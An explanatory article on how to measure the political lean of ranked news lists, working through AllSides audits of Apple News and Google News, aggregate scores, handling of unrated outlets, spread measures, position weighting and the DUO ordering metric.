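# Measuring the political lean of a ranked list of news articles

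## What does it mean for a list of news articles to lean left or right?

News aggregators, search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants choose a few articles from a very large number and rank them. Many people now get news through such lists, and researchers and media-rating companies have tried to find out whether the lists favour one political side. They usually give each article a position on a left-right scale, called its lean, and combine these positions into one number, called an aggregate bias score. Negative numbers usually stand for the left and positive numbers for the right.

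Calculating a list's political lean takes simple arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is in first deciding which articles to count, where to get their labels and what a balanced list would look like.

### The parts of the measurement

The Apple News app collects articles from many publications. Apple's editors hand-pick the articles in the "Top Stories" section at the top of the app. Every user sees the same articles there, including any from outlets they have blocked. AllSides, an American company that rates the political lean of news outlets, recorded the section at 10 a.m. US Eastern time each day from 6 to 19 October 2025 to check whether the app drew more on one side than the other. *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) lists the articles with AllSides' rating of each outlet. The section contained six articles on 6 October.

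| Rank | Story | Outlet | AllSides rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court turns down Ghislaine Maxwell's appeal | The Hill | Centre | 0 |
| 2 | Judge halts Trump's use of the National Guard in Portland | NBC News | Lean Left | −1 |
| 3 | Talks on Gaza begin | Reuters | Centre | 0 |
| 4 | Blizzard on Mount Everest | BBC News | Centre | 0 |
| 5 | Nobel Prize in medicine | CNN | Lean Left | −1 |
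| 6 | A private jet without windows | Wall Street Journal (news pages) | Centre | 0 |

The values are AllSides' five ratings coded as −2 (Left), −1 (Lean Left), 0 (Centre), +1 (Lean Right) and +2 (Right). The ranks are based on the assumption that AllSides' table lists the articles in the order they appeared on the screen.

An auditor needs articles, a label for each, the order in which the platform showed them, a rule for combining the labels, and something to compare the result with. The six rows supply the first three. The first k articles that a platform shows, in order, are called a top-k list, so this is a top-6 list. The simplest rule is to average the labels. The six labels here add up to −2, so their average is −0.33, a third of the way from Centre to Lean Left.

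The table uses outlet labels, which give every article the rating of the publication that ran it. AllSides rates outlets mainly through blind surveys and panels of reviewers from across the political spectrum. An auditor can instead give each article its own label, called an article label, based on its text or audience. With outlet labels, anyone can score a list in minutes without opening an article, but a Wall Street Journal news article counts as Centre regardless of its content.

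The six rows alone don't show whether −0.33 is a large lean, because that requires a comparison. Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues argue in *On Measuring Bias in Online Information* that the bias of a list of results can be defined only relative to some "ground truth" or norm, and that finding this norm is the hardest part of measuring bias. The norm might be the mix of articles the platform had to choose from, the support for each party in the polls, or a list compiled by outside experts. The mix of left, centre and right that an auditor treats as balanced is called the reference distribution. Two auditors with different reference distributions can disagree about which way the same six articles lean.

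The maker of a political-lean scale chooses where to put zero, so zero does not necessarily mean balance. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) scores websites from −1 to +1 by who shares them on Twitter. A site gets 0 when equal proportions of the Democrats and Republicans in the study's panel shared it. Robertson, Green and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not imply neutrality, and that a list slightly to the left of zero is therefore not proof of a left-leaning bias.

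The choice of comparison also determines whether a score measures only the ranking system's effect or also reflects the material it had to rank. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separate the two for Twitter search. When a user searches for "Bernie Sanders", the system gathers all tweets that contain the name and then ranks them. Each tweet has a bias score. The input bias is the average score of all the gathered tweets, which is the lean a user would expect to see if Twitter showed matching tweets at random. The ranking bias is the difference between the ranked list's lean and the input bias, which is the part that the ranking system added. A list can therefore lean left because the gathered tweets lean left, because the ranking shifts it left, or because a strong shift to the right in the ranking only partly offsets the left lean of the gathered tweets.

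Outsiders see only the last stage at Apple News. Publishers send articles to Apple through feeds, and Apple's editors chose the six on the screen from these. Without a record of every article the editors received on the morning of 6 October, nobody can tell how much of the −0.33 came from the articles publishers sent and how much came from Apple's choices.

### Being for something and being on the left

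Another way to label an article is by its stance, which is whether it argues for or against a proposition. People easily confuse stance with lean. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2021) built their study of Google and Bing news results, *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, around the difference. They searched both engines for 57 debate questions from ProCon.org, a non-profit website on controversial topics, including "Should Abortion Be Legal?" and "Should the United States Maintain Its Embargo against Cuba?" An article that answers yes to either question has a "pro" stance, but yes is the liberal answer on abortion and the conservative answer on the embargo.

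Gezici and colleagues used two rounds of paid online labelling to get from stance to lean. In the first, three workers read each article and marked it as pro, against, neutral or not relevant to the question. In the second, five workers looked at each question alone and said which ideological group would answer it favourably in the current climate, and the majority answer was used. If that answer was "liberal", pro articles were labelled liberal and against articles conservative, and if it was "conservative", the labels were reversed. For some questions, such as whether any vaccines should be compulsory for children, the answer was "both or neither". An article's stance on these questions didn't indicate its lean, so they were left out of the ideological analysis.

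The average stance of a list of articles can differ widely from its average political lean. Suppose a search engine returns four articles, two in favor of abortion and two in favor of the embargo. If each article scores +1 for pro and −1 for against, the average stance is +1, the maximum. If each scores −1 for liberal and +1 for conservative, the average lean is 0, because the two abortion articles are liberal and the two embargo articles are conservative. If the embargo articles opposed the embargo instead, the average stance would be 0 and the average lean −1. A search engine could therefore pass a test for balanced stances while returning only liberal articles.

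Stance also depends on how the question is worded. If the question changes from whether the United States should keep its embargo to whether it should lift it, every pro article becomes an against article. The articles' lean stays the same, because the political side that favours the proposition changes too.

Another weakness of the conversion is that it allows each side only one answer per question. If a free-market conservative who wants to trade with Cuba writes an article against the embargo, the procedure labels it liberal. Such errors could be common on questions that split a party evenly. Stance is also of little use for a front page like Apple's, because there is no single proposition that all six articles support or oppose. The Portland article, for example, reports a court ruling, and the Everest article reports a rescue. Auditors of such pages therefore label lean directly, nearly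 always based on the outlet.

### Which articles got in, and what is in them

A list can favour one side through which articles it includes (indexical bias) or through what those articles contain (content bias). Gezici and colleagues trace both terms to Abbe Mowshowitz and Akira Kawaguchi.

In *Measuring search engine bias*, Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi (2005) measured indexical bias by comparing the web addresses that one search engine returned for a query with those that a collection of search engines returned. A greater deviation meant a greater bias. This measure doesn't require anyone to read the pages, and it works for any subject, political or not. In the thesis *A Study on Content Bias of Web Search Engines*, Chen (2003) objected that indexical bias gives only a partial view, because two search engines can have the same indexical bias while the content behind their links differs.

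The same objection applies to news. If Apple's editors replace NBC's article on the National Guard with an angrier one, also from NBC, the outlet label doesn't change, so the score stays at −0.33. If they instead replace NBC's article with one from Reuters on the same subject, the average moves to −0.17, even if the two texts hardly differ. A score built on outlet labels essentially measures selection. Content affects it only indirectly, through the general impression that raters have formed of a publication over many articles.

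The editors of a news page choose which subjects to cover and which outlet's article to use for each. Outlet labels reflect only the choice of outlet, though the choice of subject may well be more political. For example, a front page that led every day with one party's failures would score 0 if all its articles came from Centre-rated outlets.

Later papers use the same terms differently. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) uses "indexical bias" to mean bias in the order of documents. In its example, a reader gets equal numbers of articles favouring capitalism and socialism. The list scores 1, the worst possible score, if all the capitalist articles come first, and 0 if the two kinds are well mixed, even though the articles are the same. Pitoura and colleagues use "content bias" for any case where one aspect takes up too much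 of the results, whoever the user is. They contrast it with user bias, where users get different results because of a trait such as gender or race. Their content bias therefore includes much of what Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi would call indexical. *Search Engine Result Bias* (Gwebu and Wang, 2005) quotes an older definition that covers both selection and order, in which bias is "undue inclusion or exclusion" of items, or undue prominence for some at the expense of others. Two studies that report on "indexical bias" may therefore have measured different things.

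### What the platform offers and what people choose

Which of the six articles people opened is a separate question from which ones they were offered. Robertson and colleagues use three terms to distinguish what people see from what they open. Exposure is the links that people see while using a platform. Follows are the links that they open immediately after seeing them on the platform. Engagement is all the links that they open, on the platform or elsewhere on the web. The researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved a copy of each page of Google results that appeared on their screens. They got the rest of the data from the volunteers' browsing records.

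The same list can give very different numbers at these stages. If every Apple News reader on 6 October had opened only the NBC article, the average lean of what they opened would have been −1. If they had all opened only the private jet article, it would have been 0. The average lean of what Apple offered is −0.33 in both cases. A platform-side measure, which measures what is offered, is suited to testing whether Apple's selection leans, but not whether its readers have a one-sided news diet.

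Two common worries about online news are the "filter bubble", in which a platform's algorithm narrows what a person sees, and the "echo chamber", in which the person narrows it through their own choices. Either would leave partisans with articles that suit their views, so click records alone cannot show which one occurred.

Political lean is harder to attribute to the platform in search results than on a front page, because part of any lean in Google's results may come from the words the user chose for the query. Apple's "Top Stories" uses no query or personal history, so an auditor who opens the app can treat the list as the one Apple was offering everyone at that moment.

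### Do stories without politics count?

Three of the six stories on 6 October, those about the blizzard, the Nobel Prize and the jet, have little to do with left-right politics. Yet CNN's article on the Nobel Prize, given for research into the immune system, contributes −1, which is half of the total and as much as NBC's article on the National Guard contributes.

The auditor has three options, and with a plain average they come out as follows.

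| Treatment of the three stories | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Count them with their outlets' labels | 0, −1, 0, 0, −1, 0 | −0.33 |
| Leave them out | 0, −1, 0 | −0.33 |
| Keep them, but with the value 0 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.17 |

The first two agree by chance. If Apple had taken the Nobel story from Reuters, the average over all six stories would be −0.17, but the average over the three political stories would still be −0.33.

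Weinzierl and Mastrine count every article, political or not. They considered only the outlet, for the sake of objectivity, so no one at AllSides had to decide whether a given story is political, a decision that could itself be slanted. Counting every article also makes sense because a place in "Top Stories" is valuable to a publisher whatever the subject, and a reader who comes to CNN for the Nobel Prize may stay for the politics. On this view, the score measures how Apple divides attention among outlets, and a story about a blizzard counts as much as one about a court ruling. The score is misleading when read as the political slant of the articles on the page.

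Gezici and colleagues come close to the third option. In their simplest measure, a neutral or irrelevant article adds nothing to either side but still counts as one of the ten results, so a list with many such articles scores closer to zero. They also had less of a problem because they chose controversial questions themselves, whereas an auditor of a front page can't choose what is in the news that day.

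Leaving stories out, or setting them to zero, requires a line between political and non-political, which is hard to draw even in this short list. Ghislaine Maxwell's appeal is a criminal case, but one with lasting political effects. The Gaza talks are political, but not primarily a dispute between the American left and right. If the Maxwell story is left out along with the other three, two articles remain and the average is −0.50. An auditor drawing such a line would do well to write the rule down first and have it applied by someone who cannot see which outlet ran each story.

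## How are the labels of a set of articles combined into one score?

The labels of Apple's six top stories on 6 October average −0.33, but an auditor could also report that a third of the articles came from left-wing outlets, or that articles from left-wing outlets outnumbered those from right-wing outlets by two to none. None of these scores depends on the order of the articles, which the next section covers. The scores differ in how they treat articles from Centre outlets and from unrated outlets, so the choice of score can change which of two platforms looks more one-sided.

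Two AllSides audits from late 2025 are good test cases. The Apple audit covered the app's "Top Stories" and "Trending Stories" sections. In *Google News Bias Analysis, 2025*, Weinzierl and Mastrine (2025) recorded the "Top Stories", "U.S." and "World" sections of the Google News homepage from 17 to 30 November. The articles in the two reports' tables add up as follows.

| | Left | Lean Left | Centre | Lean Right | Right | Unrated | Total |
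|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple News | 26 (16%) | 57 (34%) | 39 (23%) | 1 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 40 (24%) | 166 |
| Google News | 26 (12%) | 134 (61%) | 54 (25%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 218 |

### Shares, differences, ratios and means

Let n be the number of articles, L the number from outlets rated Left or Lean Left, and R the number from outlets rated Lean Right or Right.

The simplest score is the left share, L/n, which auditors usually publish next to the right share, R/n. A Centre article lowers the left share by the same amount as a Right article, so Google's left share would still be 73% if all 54 of its Centre articles were replaced with articles from Fox News.

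The right share minus the left share, (R − L)/n, does reflect that change. It ranges from −1 when every article comes from the left to +1 when every article comes from the right, and Centre articles move it towards zero. Google's score is (2 − 160)/218 = −0.72, and it would be −0.48 with the 54 extra Fox articles.

The left-to-right ratio is L/R. Apple's is 83/4, or about 20.8 articles from the left for each one from the right. Centre articles don't affect the ratio.

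The mean lean, which was −0.33 for the six stories, uses all five categories. Apple's ratings sum to 26 × (−2) + 57 × (−1) + 39 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = −102, and dividing by its 126 rated articles gives −0.81. Google's ratings sum to −182, and −182/216 is −0.84. Right share minus left share is the same calculation with Left and Lean Left both set to −1, and Lean Right and Right both set to +1.

| Score | Apple, all 166 | Google, all 218 | Apple, 126 rated | Google, 216 rated |
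|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left share | 50% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Right share | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Right share minus left share | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.73 |
| Left-to-right ratio | 20.8 | 80 | 20.8 | 80 |
| Mean lean (unrated = 0 in the "all" columns) | −0.61 | −0.83 | −0.81 | −0.84 |

Google looks far more one-sided than Apple when judged by the left share of all articles, but the two are almost level when judged by the mean lean of the rated articles. Most of the gap in left share comes from Apple's 40 unrated articles, which count in the denominator but never as left. Excluding them shrinks the gap from 23 percentage points to 8. The mean closes most of the remaining gap because it counts a Left article double, and the 26 Left articles on each platform make up 21% of Apple's rated articles but only 12% of Google's.

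All of this assumes the rating scheme has a Centre category. In 2018 a claim circulated that 96% of Google's news results about Donald Trump came from left-wing outlets. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, traced it to a study by the website PJ Media, which had used a chart that labelled anything not overtly conservative as "left", including Reuters and the Associated Press. If the Centre outlets in the 2025 tallies are also counted as left, the left share of rated articles becomes 97% for Apple and 99% for Google.

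### Articles from outlets without a rating

Coverage is the share of articles in a list that have a label. It is 99% for Google and 76% for Apple, and only 63% for Apple's "Trending Stories", where many articles come from lifestyle magazines.

An auditor who leaves unrated articles in the denominator and gives them the value 0 is treating them as Centre. An auditor who drops them is assuming that they would split between left and right as the rated ones do. Neither assumption is very convincing for Apple. Six of its 40 unrated articles come from Popular Mechanics, on subjects such as an archaeological find and a Ukrainian missile, and 12 come from BuzzFeed. In the audit of Yahoo four months earlier, Weinzierl, Ashcraft and Mastrine (2025), in *Yahoo! News Analysis, 2025*, listed BuzzFeed as Left. With that rating for the 12 articles, Apple's mean lean moves from −0.81 to −0.91, which puts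 it to the left of Google. (The extremes that the unrated articles allow belong with the other tests of changing labels, further on.)

The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative media watchdog, avoids the problem by collecting only rated stories. Each morning, its researchers took the top 20 AllSides-rated stories on each app. Coverage is then always 100%, but the 20 stories are no longer the first 20 that a reader sees. At Apple's coverage of 76%, an auditor would have to check about 26 articles to find 20 rated ones.

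Unrated articles can also distort comparisons over time. Weinzierl and colleagues report that 55% of Yahoo's top homepage stories came from the left in 2022 and 53% in 2025, almost no change. But the unrated share fell from 32% to 12%, partly because AllSides had rated more outlets. Among rated articles alone, the left share fell from about 81% to 60%. Some of that fall may be real, and some may come from newly rated outlets that were on Yahoo all along. Applying one set of ratings to both years' articles would show how much of the fall is real.

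Sometimes the denominator changes without comment. *White House Wire Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl, Ashcraft and Mastrine, 2025) covers 140 items from White House Wire, a news page that the Trump administration launched in May 2025. Of these, 61 were the White House's own press releases and posts, and 57% of the other 79 came from outlets on the right. AllSides' *We Rated Our Own Bias* (2025) gives the same 57% as a share of the page's total content, but as a share of all 140 items it would be about 32%.

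### Why ratios are unstable

Ratios are mostly noise when one side is nearly absent. The smaller side of Google's 80 to 1 ratio consists of two articles, both from Fox News and about the shooting of National Guard members in Washington. Weinzierl and Mastrine's data is also missing six articles from 27 November because of a collection error. If one of the six came from Fox News and the rest from Centre outlets, the true ratio would be 53 to 1, but the mean lean would move only from −0.84 to −0.81.

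Rounding also distorts the ratio. Apple's right-hand count was four articles, three from Fox News and one from The Telegraph. Dividing the published 50% by the published 2% for Right gives 25, but adding the published 1% for Lean Right to the 2% first gives about 17. The unrounded figures in AllSides' *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026), 0.6% for Lean Right and 1.8% for Right, reproduce the ratio of 20.8. Rounding barely changes the mean lean, however, which is −0.80 when calculated from the published percentages.

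The ratio is undefined when R is zero, as in Apple's "Top Stories" section, where 44 of the 82 articles came from the left and none from the right. A common fix is to add a small amount to both counts, but the result then depends mainly on the amount added. Adding a half gives 89 to 1, and adding one gives 45 to 1. Another option is (R − L)/(R + L), which stays between −1 and +1 and is defined as long as the list has an article from either side. Apple scores −0.91 on it and Google −0.98. This score still leaves out Centre articles, so a list of 99 Centre articles and one Lean Left article scores −1, the same as a list of 100 Left articles.

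### How far is Left from Lean Left?

The mean lean avoids these problems, but it requires an assumption about how far apart the categories are. Coding them as −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 places a Left outlet exactly twice as far from the centre as a Lean Left one, whereas the ratings establish only that it is further out.

The comparison between Apple and Google depends on that distance. Suppose Lean Left and Lean Right stay at −1 and +1, while Left and Right move to −w and +w.

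| Value of w | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 | −0.73 |
| 2 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −0.95 |

The two platforms tie when w is about 2.46, and above that Apple leans further left. An auditor who would rather not choose w can report the median, which is the category of the middle article when all the rated articles are ordered from left to right. The median doesn't depend on the distances between categories, and it is Lean Left for both platforms. But it would stay at Lean Left even after quite large changes in either list.

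AllSides also has a finer scale, the Media Bias Meter, which gives each outlet a number between −6 and +6. Left covers −6 to −3, Lean Left −2.99 to −1 and Centre −0.99 to +0.99, with the same bounds mirrored on the right. In the panel reviews behind these numbers, the left, centre and right reviewers count equally as groups. The midpoints of Left and Lean Left are −4.5 and about −2, so a typical Left outlet is about 2.25 times as far from zero as a typical Lean Left one. The meter also keeps differences that the five-step code loses. Reuters is at −0.8, which is Centre but only 0.2 from Lean Left, so a small leftward change in its rating would move every Reuters article by a full step in the five-step code.

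### How AllSides scores an aggregator

Aggregators have scores on the same meter, which runs from −6 to +6. The Dallas Express, a Texas news site, lists −1.62 for Google News and −1.57 for Apple News. It calls these scores "bias ratios", but they are positions on the scale.

Neither the Apple report nor the Google report gives a formula. The White House Wire audit describes the method most clearly. In it, Weinzierl and colleagues report an average rating of 1.74 for the featured news sources. AllSides then set the page's rating at 2.50 to account for the White House's own material.

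A rough calculation supports the idea that the meter is normally an average over rated articles. The calculation places every article at the midpoint of its outlet's category. It covers Apple, Google and three other aggregators that AllSides audited in 2025: Yahoo, SmartNews and RealClearPolitics. The SmartNews data come from AllSides' *SmartNews* page, and *RealClearPolitics Bias* (Ashcraft, 2026) reports the RealClearPolitics mix.

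| Aggregator | Midpoint average, unrated left out | Midpoint average, unrated as 0 | AllSides' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | −1.74 | −1.72 | −1.62 |
| Apple News | −1.71 | −1.30 | −1.57 |
| Yahoo News | −1.70 | −1.50 | −1.55 |
| SmartNews | −0.81 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| RealClearPolitics | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Google has almost no unrated articles, so the error in its row, about 0.12 too far left, comes from using midpoints. With unrated articles left out, correcting Apple and Yahoo by the same amount gives −1.59 and −1.58, close to the published ratings. Counting unrated articles as zeros fits much worse, and for SmartNews, where 30% of articles were unrated, it fits poorly even before any correction. AllSides therefore seems to leave unrated articles out of the meter but include them in the percentages published beside it.

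This explains how platforms with very different left shares can get the same rating. Yahoo and Bing are both rated −1.55, although AllSides' *How Biased is Bing News?* (2026) puts Bing's left share at 72% and Yahoo's at 53%. Yahoo had more unrated articles, a larger share from Left outlets and none from Right ones. The meter also isn't independent evidence that Apple and Google are close, because it averages much the same labels in much the same way as the simple mean.

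AllSides' ratings can also include reviewers' judgement, so they aren't always plain averages. The Drudge Report, a page of links, had a rating of +0.93 in July 2025, although AllSides' last audit had found 49% of its articles on the left and 10% on the right. Reviewers had judged that its headlines and choice of stories appealed to the right (Weinzierl, Ashcraft and Mastrine, 2025, *Drudge Report Bias Analysis, 2025*). A new audit in August moved the rating to −0.92, but the midpoint calculation gives −1.52. Before comparing aggregators on the meter, it is worth checking whether their ratings include reviewers' judgement.

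### The same average from very different lists

A list of ten Centre articles and a list of five Left and five Right articles can both have a mean near zero. For example, according to AllSides' *NewsBreak* page, 60% of the news app's articles in December 2025 came from outlets on the left, 20% from outlets on the right and only 8% from Centre outlets. The average was −0.42, and AllSides moved the app from Lean Left to Centre.

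Ratings of single outlets have the same ambiguity. Ad Fontes Media, which also rates news outlets, explains in *Media Bias Chart with logos of 109 websites* that a website can be in its middle category because its content has little bias, because its left and right content average out, or because it has a centrist bias.

Reporting a measure of spread next to the mean removes much of the ambiguity. The variance is the average squared distance of the articles from the list's mean m:

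variance = ((x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / n

In the list of five Left and five Right articles, the mean is 0 and every article is 2 away from it, so the variance is 2² = 4, the highest possible on this scale. In the all-Centre list, every article is at the mean, so the variance is 0.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the articles fill the five categories. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the categories,

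entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty category adds nothing. The result is 0 when all the articles fall in one category and 1 when each category has a fifth of them. For five Left and five Right articles the sum in brackets is 2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by ln 5, which is 1.61, gives 0.43.

| Ten-article list | Mean lean | Variance | Normalised entropy |
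|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five Left, five Right | 0 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Two from each category | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Five Left, five Lean Left | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Entropy ignores which categories are neighbours, so it is 0.43 both for a list split between the two extremes and for one drawn entirely from the left. Variance distinguishes the two lists, but it is largest for the polarised one, so a high variance doesn't indicate a good mix. An auditor needs entropy to check whether readers see the whole range of outlets, and variance to measure how far apart the articles are.

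The same measures work on the real tallies, with unrated articles left out.

| Aggregator | Mean lean | Variance | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartNews "World" section, 2023 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| AllSides' own news roundups, 2025 | 0.03 | 1.51 | 0.96 |
| RealClearPolitics, 2025 | 0.09 | 2.32 | 0.98 |
| Apple News, 2025 | −0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Google News, 2025 | −0.84 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

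The first three have means close to zero, but their distributions differ. SmartNews took 99% of its "World" articles from Centre outlets. AllSides and RealClearPolitics both use all five categories, but Ashcraft found that RealClearPolitics took 45% of its articles from Left and Right outlets and only 14% from Centre ones, while AllSides took 27% and 30%. Apple and Google also have similar means but different variances. Apple's articles are more spread out, partly because a larger share of them come from Left outlets and partly because its four articles from the right are so far from the mean. Excluding articles from the right on both platforms would shrink the gap in variance from 0.30 to 0.16.

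These tallies pool articles from many days. A page that showed only Left outlets on Mondays and only Right outlets on Tuesdays would have a pooled variance of 4, and so would a page that showed five of each every day. The auditor has to calculate the mean and the spread of each day's list before averaging across days to tell the two pages apart.

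## How much should an article's position count?

Apple's six stories average −0.33 in any order. But readers look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so many auditors give each article a position weight, the share of the score that depends on the article at a given rank. They must then decide how quickly the weights should fall from one rank to the next, and experiments on readers offer little guidance.

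### Does the order of a list change minds?

The best-known evidence comes from search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) reported five experiments in which rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, puts the total at 4,556 participants in the United States and India. It proposes that people learn to trust the top result because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer comes first, and that they go on trusting it when a question has no single right answer. If so, the effect could be weaker on a news front page, where readers don't learn to trust the top article in the same way.

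Later experiments have also found the effect, including three with 3,600 people in 39 countries, reported in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017). *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) provides the cleanest test of order alone. Its participants, recruited in 2016, had no strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality, and were given up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. For the experiment on AI, five reviewers had rated 30 real web pages from most favourable to most hostile. One group saw the pages in that order, another in reverse, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. The number of people who chose the favoured view rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for homosexuality.

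These percentages are easy to mistake for percentage points. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups preferred the favoured view before searching, and 155 did afterwards. That is 25% more people, but a rise of about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. The setting was extreme, because few real lists run from one side's strongest pages to the other's, and real readers are rarely all undecided.

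Ziems and colleagues ran a separate test to validate DUO, their measure of bias in the order of documents. American adults rated a statement, such as one calling anarchism a viable alternative to the state, from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). They then saw up to ten search results in either the most or the least biased order, wrote a summary of their opinion and rated the statement again. Ziems and colleagues checked whether the direction and size of the bias predicted the second rating after accounting for the first.

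| Documents | Participants | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model, everyone | 200 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Written by a language model, people who clicked a result | 19 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Real web pages, everyone | 225 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Real web pages, people who clicked a result | 99 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if order had no effect. The bias score in the test runs from −1 to +1, so an effect of 0.39 implies a gap of about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale between people who saw one side first and those who saw the other first. But the effect is clear only among people who opened a result. They decided whether to click after seeing their list, so the clickers in the two groups may have differed in more than the order they saw.

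The order of results can evidently influence undecided people who read them for a single question. None of these experiments tested a front page of unrelated stories. They also didn't measure how much more the first result matters than the second, so the curves that auditors use to weight positions are conventions.

### Three sets of weights

Kulshrestha and colleagues average the running averages. They take the lean of the first article, then the mean of the first two, then the mean of the first three, and so on down to rank k, and average those k numbers. The first article enters every running average and the last enters only one. Collecting the terms gives the weight at rank r:

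w(r) = (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/k) / k

The score is the average lean of the articles a reader has seen, if the reader is equally likely to stop after any article in the list. In a list of five, the first article's weight is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.46, and the fifth's is (1/5)/5 = 0.04.

Gezici and colleagues use two other curves, both from research on the quality of search results. Rank-biased precision gives rank r the weight

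(1 − p) × p^(r−1)

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the chance that a reader goes on from one article to the next. Gezici and colleagues set p at 0.8, so each article counts 80% as much as the one above it. A reader who behaved like this would look at five articles on average in an endless list.

The logarithmic discount gives rank r the weight 1/log₂(r+1), which is 1 for the first article, 0.63 for the second and 0.50 for the third. The weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

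Neither set of weights adds up to 1 in a short list. Over ten results, the rank-biased weights total 0.89 and the logarithmic ones 4.54. Gezici and colleagues report the raw weighted sums, so a score of 0.5 would be a large bias on the first measure and a small one on the second. Dividing each weight by the total puts both measures on the same scale as the plain mean. For a list of five, this gives the following weights:

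| Rank | Plain mean | Running averages | Rank-biased, p = 0.8 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

In a list of five, the first article counts about eleven times as much as the fifth under running averages, but only about two and a half times as much under the other two methods. The relative weights under running averages also depend on the length of the list. The second article counts 56% as much as the first in a list of five and 66% as much in a list of ten. Under rank-biased precision, it always counts 80% as much.

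The weight given to position can determine whether a study finds a difference. When Gezici and colleagues compared the average size of Google's and Bing's ideological bias, the difference was significant under both weighted scores but not under the unweighted one.

### Reordering the six stories

For six articles, the running-average weights are 0.41, 0.24, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. Apple's two Lean Left articles, from NBC and CNN, were second and fifth, so the score is −(0.24 + 0.06) = −0.30. The table shows how each score changes if Apple puts the same two articles at the top or bottom.

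| Position of the two Lean Left articles | Plain mean | Running averages | Rank-biased, p = 0.8 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | −0.33 | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Second and fifth (as shown) | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| Fifth and sixth | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

In Apple's actual order, the weights hardly matter because one of the two articles was near the top and the other near the bottom. The running-average score differs by a factor of seven between the other two orders, although the articles are the same. Subtracting the plain mean leaves the part due to order, which is −0.32 with the two articles at the top, +0.03 in the actual order and +0.24 with them at the bottom.

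Weighting by position makes the score less stable because it depends mostly on the top few articles. If the labels in a list vary independently, a running-average score of six articles fluctuates as much as a plain mean of fewer than four. A wrong label at the top also changes the score more. Rating The Hill as Lean Left instead of Centre would move the plain mean by 0.17 and the running-average score by 0.41.

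Missing labels cause a similar problem. Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest dropping an unlabelled article and renumbering the rest. If The Hill had no label, NBC's article would become the first of five, and the position-weighted score would go from −0.30 to −0.55, while the plain mean would go only from −0.33 to −0.40. Keeping the original ranks and dividing by the total weight of the labelled articles gives −0.51, which is not much better. A quarter of Apple's articles are unlabelled, so an auditor who weights by position should also report how often the top article has no label.

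### DUO: measuring order without left-right labels

All these scores need a label for every article. Ziems and colleagues designed DUO (Discounted Uniformity of Perspectives) to work without labels. For each debate question, a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) writes eight articles, four for each side. An embedding model then turns each article into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in which the eight articles differ most. Because the articles argue for opposite sides, this direction should represent their disagreement. A search result's polarisation score is its position along this direction.

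DUO then calculates the variance of these scores for the first article, the first two, the first three and so on. The variances below are for the earlier example of three capitalist (C) and three socialist (S) articles, with scores of +1 and −1.

| Order | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 | Top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C S S S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |
| C S C S C S | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

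A logarithmic discount makes the variances near the top count most. Rescaling the total then gives a score from 0 (best mixed) to 1 (worst). (The formula printed in the paper measures distances from the mean of the whole list, which would make every variance in this table 1. The figures here use the mean of the articles down to each rank, as the paper's own illustration requires.)

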